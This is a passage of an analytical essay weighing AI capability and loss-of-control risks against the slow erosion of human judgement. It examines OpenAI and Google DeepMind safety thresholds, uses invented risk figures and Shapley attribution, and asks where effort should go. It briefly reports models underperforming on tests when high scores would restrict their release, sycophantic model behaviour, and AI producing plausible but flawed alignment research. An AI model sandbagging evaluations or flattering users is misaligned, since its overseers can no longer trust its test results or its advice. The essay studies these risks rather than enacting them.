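The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel in 2025 that groups AI risks differently. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) classes sycophancy and loss of control together as alignment risks, since in both cases an AI's behaviour departs from human goals. The report discusses *epistemic erosion*, the gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood, under information and democracy.

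Neither group of experts ranks the dangers. The UN panel warns that poor risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes and counts epistemic erosion among the "foundational threats to democratic society", but it gives no common scale for comparing them. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it does not assess episodes like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

The two assessments are not independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kasirzadeh and Acemoglu also contributed to the first. Their published views differ so widely that they would probably have struggled to agree on a ranking.

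### Why company thresholds favour capabilities

AI companies can't leave the question open, because they have to decide which dangers are serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI originally tracked four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability of models to act on their own. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle that risk in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

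OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria that a danger must now meet before OpenAI tracks it. The table applies these criteria to the gradual weakening of judgement, which OpenAI has not done.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does weakened judgement meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm | Yes, though nobody has observed the whole path |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | No, because the effect depends on users and builds up over years |
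| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Possibly: a loss of $200 for each of a billion users would be enough |
| Net new | Harm that people could not cause without frontier AI, using tools from 2021, for example | Partly, since people lost skills to earlier tools, but in fewer kinds of work |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to repair | Not instantaneous, but perhaps irremediable |

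The clearest failure is in measurement. A threshold is useful when a company can test a model before release and knows what to do if the model exceeds it. For example, OpenAI won't release a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon without strong safeguards against misuse.

Suppose a company wanted to set a similar threshold for effects on judgement. Suppose also that using its assistant lowers the accuracy of people's unaided decisions by one percentage point a year, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, the company would have to follow about 1,600 users and 1,600 non-users for a year, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. After a month, the decline would be only a twelfth of a point, and detecting it would take 144 times as many people, or about 450,000 in total.

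Even if the company could measure the decline perfectly, it would have no obvious place to set a threshold. A model that can break into a hardened network is clearly different from one that can't, but a two-point loss of accuracy is not clearly different from a one-point loss. Many people also use several assistants, so no single company would be responsible for the whole decline.

Persuasion is much easier to measure, since researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Measurement problems therefore don't explain why OpenAI dropped it. OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of research categories, which covers dangers that don't yet meet its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the omission, saying he had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best features of the original framework. Fortune (2025) reported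 similar criticism from others.

Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o. Keeping persuasion on its list of risks might not have stopped the release. A test of whether a model can change people's opinions could easily miss a model that agrees with the opinions they already have.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios that its new tests for this included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In April 2026, the company added lower warning levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner.

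Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, next to weapons and cyberattacks, so its manipulation threshold covers people who use a model to manipulate others. An assistant that weakened its users' judgement through honest advice would not reach that threshold, however many users it had.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet European and Californian rules, and the European rules are probably why manipulation returned. METR (2025) based an example of a company safety framework mainly on the EU's code of practice, and a later version of that example has the same four main risks.

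OpenAI sets out three levels of risk for each of the other dangers but none for manipulation, which it thinks companies may handle better by monitoring models after release. The risks it covers include single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If a billion users each lost $200, the damage would be 200 times that sum but would not come from a single incident.

A danger's place on these lists therefore depends largely on whether it is sudden and whether a company can test for it. Both are poor evidence of how large the danger is. Capability tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would restrict their release.

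Thresholds for judgement may work better in the places where people use AI. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A hospital could regularly have its radiologists read some scans unaided, and give them more practice if they missed too many tumours. This would be far easier than measuring the judgement of a billion people, because the hospital would be testing only its own staff, on scans where it knows the right answers.

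### Arguments for putting capability first

One argument for putting capability first is that it could cause a catastrophe sooner. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold in five years. Officials and doctors, by contrast, train and retire over decades, so a decline in their judgement may take that long to cause the most harm.

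But the danger that arrives first is not always the one to work on first. Suppose a disaster caused by AI capability is likely in five years and takes three years to prepare for. A severe shortage of experienced officials is likely in 25 years but takes 24 years to prevent, because nobody can acquire 20 years of experience any faster. Preparation for the AI disaster can then wait two years, while preparation for the shortage can wait only one. (All these figures are invented.)

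A stronger argument is that nobody could reverse human extinction or learn from it, whereas people can relearn a skill. Suppose humanity would otherwise have another thousand good years. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad, in expectation, as making all thousand years 1% worse. If weakened judgement made life 1% worse for 30 years before people recovered, the harm would be about 33 times smaller.

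This comparison depends on whether people recover. If the decline in judgement were permanent, the two harms in the example would be equal. The capability account's worst outcome may not be permanent either, since people might be able to regain control at great sacrifice. Permanence is a good reason to rank extinction above a temporary loss of skill, but it doesn't settle how to rank a loss of control that takes great sacrifice to reverse against a permanent change in values.

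Some people hope that aligned AI could later repair the damage AI had done to human judgement. If it could, it would make sense to focus first on keeping AI under control. Current systems give this hope some support. AI has corrected people's false beliefs in experiments, and an AI tutor that gave hints avoided the harm to learning that an ordinary chatbot caused.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), computer scientist Wei Dai points out that machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike their training, and argues that human values may be just as fragile. Even an aligned AI could give people power faster than their moral understanding develops. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive while trying to help.

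Dai calls such weaknesses human safety problems. They complicate the plan to repair judgement later because an AI that does what people want will follow the values they have at the time. Suppose that by 2040 people have become so used to AI companions that they no longer mind losing touch with their friends. An AI aligned with them would have no reason to restore what they cared about in 2025, and they wouldn't ask it to.

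Developers could try to prevent this by building AI that protects people's ability to reflect, for example by showing them the best opposing arguments before a major decision. But somebody would still have to decide which changes in values were harmful and which were progress. Dai's argument shows that alignment in the narrow sense of doing what people want may not be enough, though it doesn't show that repair is impossible.

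Repair also requires an AI that really is aligned, and researchers increasingly use AI to work on alignment itself. The researcher John Wentworth argues that AI is most likely to lead to disaster by producing "slop", work that looks right but isn't, rather than by scheming against people. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, finds this argument plausible in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). Researchers might wrongly believe they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence on that basis.

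Suppose an AI proposes 100 solutions to an alignment problem, of which 10 are sound. Human reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. They end up with 9 sound solutions and 18 flawed ones. If years of relying on AI made the reviewers accept 40% of the flawed ones, they would end up with 9 sound and 36 flawed. The share of accepted solutions that were sound would fall from a third to a fifth.

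In this scenario the AI has no hostile aim, and people fail to see that its research is wrong. The resulting disaster could still be the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Demski also sees some overlap between making AI safer and making it more capable, since an AI that reasoned more coherently would produce less slop. If 20 of the 100 solutions were sound, the original reviewers would accept 18 sound ones and 16 flawed ones. A more capable AI could reduce this danger while increasing others.

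### Arguments for putting judgement first

The economist Dani Rodrik (2026) writes that "an even greater risk" than job losses "is the displacement of human thought". He doesn't discuss AI systems that escape human control, so this is not an argument for the judgement account over the capability account.

Rodrik's account of his own work is more useful than the ranking. AI tools now do in half an hour what would take a research assistant several days. He still regards choosing research questions as his job, but the tools have started to suggest questions too, and they show him how other people's research relates to his. He finds the help good, which makes it tempting to hand over more. He thinks people easily slip from using AI to apply their thinking to letting it think for them.

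Liu (2026), in *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, ranks cognitive surrender as the greater danger. Liu, a student, describes classmates who finish projects with a few prompts and no longer see why they should spend years mastering a subject. This is a believable account of how people might lose the motivation to learn. But Liu never examines the case for fearing rogue machines, so the essay supports only half of the comparison.

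Supporters of this ranking can point out that the harm has already begun. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about a million people at the time, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The UN panel links sycophantic AI to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

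This evidence has limits. People who dislike hard thinking may simply use AI more, and some of the evidence about deaths comes from lawsuits, which contain families' allegations rather than proof of what caused the deaths. Harm from capability has also begun, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, and knowing that a harm has begun doesn't tell us how large it will become.

Another argument is that people may not notice their judgement getting worse. The evidence so far can't rule this out. The UN panel says researchers have snapshots of people's interactions with AI but no record of how the effects accumulate, and Bengio and colleagues know of no method for measuring the effects on society as a whole.

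Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is seriously weakening people's judgement. A study that would miss such a decline four times out of five then finds no decline. She should lower her estimate only to about 26%, so the result is barely reassuring. The difficulty of detecting a decline is a reason to fund better studies, but not a reason to raise her estimate above 30%.

The best argument for putting judgement first is that people's judgement determines how they handle every other danger, including those from AI capability. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's study of distorted judgement, made a similar point in *Why I Left Anthropic*, the letter he published when he resigned in February 2026: "our wisdom must grow in equal measure to our capacity to affect the world". He had worked on both sycophancy and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and he doesn't rank one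 danger above the other in the letter.

Taken literally, Sharma's principle may favour limits on capability. No school or parliament can make people wiser nearly as fast as AI is improving, so if wisdom has to keep pace with power, the practical way may be to slow the growth of power. That would itself take good judgement, so the principle is a reason to work on both limiting capability and improving judgement.

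Sharma also describes how hard it was for him and Anthropic to let values govern actions under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Wise people who know exactly which systems are dangerous may still build them because they expect that a rival will if they don't. Better judgement would not be enough to stop them, though it might help them negotiate a limit that applied to everyone.

The bad decisions people make without AI are a good reason to improve human judgement, but they don't support the view that AI risks stem mainly from AI's effects on judgement and values. Governments, for example, made terrible decisions about nuclear weapons long before chatbots existed.

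### When "mainly" has no answer

The calculation with a × b × H, near the start, concerned a catastrophe that required both a dangerous system and a failure of judgement. In reality, each danger might also cause some catastrophes without the other. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is as follows:

| What is present | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither danger | 0.1% | 1% |
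| Dangerous AI capability alone | 2% | 18% |
| Weakened judgement alone | 1% | 10% |
| Both | 12% | 72% |

In an invented example, a world with both dangers has a yearly risk of 12%. Removing the dangerous capability would cut the risk to 1%, a drop of 11 percentage points. Removing the weakness in judgement would cut it to 2%, a drop of 10 points. Each danger therefore seems to account for nearly all of the risk, and together they seem to account for 21 points, although the total is only 12.

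This happens because most of the risk comes from the two dangers occurring together. On its own, dangerous capability adds 1.9 points to the baseline risk, and weakened judgement adds 0.9. Including the baseline, that makes 2.9%. The remaining 9.1 points appear only when both dangers are present, and the figures give no basis for attributing them to one or the other.

The risk would reach 12% whichever danger came first, but the order can affect which one seems to be the main cause. If AI became dangerously capable before people's judgement weakened, the risk would rise by 1.9 percentage points and then by 10, and people would blame the loss of judgement. If their judgement weakened first, the risk would rise by 0.9 points and then by 11, and they would blame capability.

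The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides such a total by averaging over the possible orders. It would assign 6.45 points to capability and 5.45 to weakened judgement. This may be a fair way to share out blame, but it doesn't predict what would happen if somebody removed either danger. Anyone who called capability the main danger because of its higher score would be relying on a convention about how to split the 9.1 points.

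Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is a real medical case of this kind. Babies who have it can't properly break down a substance found in most foods that contain protein, so an ordinary diet damages their brains. The damage requires both the disorder and the diet, so it makes little sense to ask which is mainly responsible. Doctors change the diet because it is the cause they can change.

The dangers can be ranked if they hardly interact. If the risk with both present were 3% instead of 12%, removing the dangerous capability would cut it by two points, and removing the weakness in judgement would cut it by one. It would then be reasonable to call capability the main danger. Whether the dangers can be ranked therefore depends on the risk with both present, which nobody knows how to estimate. The break-ins of 2026 involved both reckless models and human mistakes, which suggests some interaction,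 but there is no sign that AI caused those mistakes.

### Choosing where to act

People can often decide what to do without settling which danger is greater. Suppose that removing part of a danger removes the same proportion of the risk that depends on it. In the world with a 12% risk, removing a tenth of the dangerous capability would cut the yearly risk by 1.1 points, and removing a tenth of the weakness in judgement would cut it by 1 point. If the money needed to remove a tenth of the dangerous capability could instead remove a fifth of the weakness in judgement, spending it on judgement would cut the risk more, by 2 points, even though capability is the slightly greater danger on every measure so far.

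When two dangers make each other worse, dividing effort between them isn't always best. Halving both would reduce the yearly risk to about 3.8%, because the 9.1 points that need both dangers would fall to a quarter. Removing the dangerous capability completely, and doing nothing about judgement, would reduce the risk to 1%. This would be the better choice if it took no more effort than halving both, but the second half of a problem is usually harder to solve than the first.

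The best reason to work on both dangers is that a remedy for either may fail. If a remedy for dangerous capability were certain to work, adding an equally certain remedy for weakened judgement would only reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. But if each remedy has a 70% chance of working, independently of the other, the expected risk is 4.3% with the capability remedy alone (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 12%) and about 1.8% with both. The second remedy then reduces the risk by about 2.5 percentage points, nearly three times the 0.9 points it would if both were certain to work.

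The two remedies might not be independent. If the officials who check whether AI is safe have weakened judgement, both remedies could fail together. The most useful precautions are therefore ones that still work when a model is badly behaved and its user isn't paying attention, such as strict limits on a system's permissions. A system that can't send money won't send it to the wrong person, even if it tries to and a user carelessly clicks "approve".

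Human review can also help, but people have limited attention. The UN panel warns that adding a human reviewer at every step doesn't automatically improve results. It recommends using people for decisions that are highly uncertain, depend heavily on context, or raise ethical questions. Reviewing these decisions would also give people practice at the kinds of judgement that matter most.

Ranking the dangers well requires some idea of how fast each is growing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" when he launched the panel's report, according to UN News (2026). To track the slow effects on judgement, researchers need to measure now how well people do without AI, while many still work that way. In 20 years there may be no comparable group left, and no way to tell how much of any decline AI had caused.
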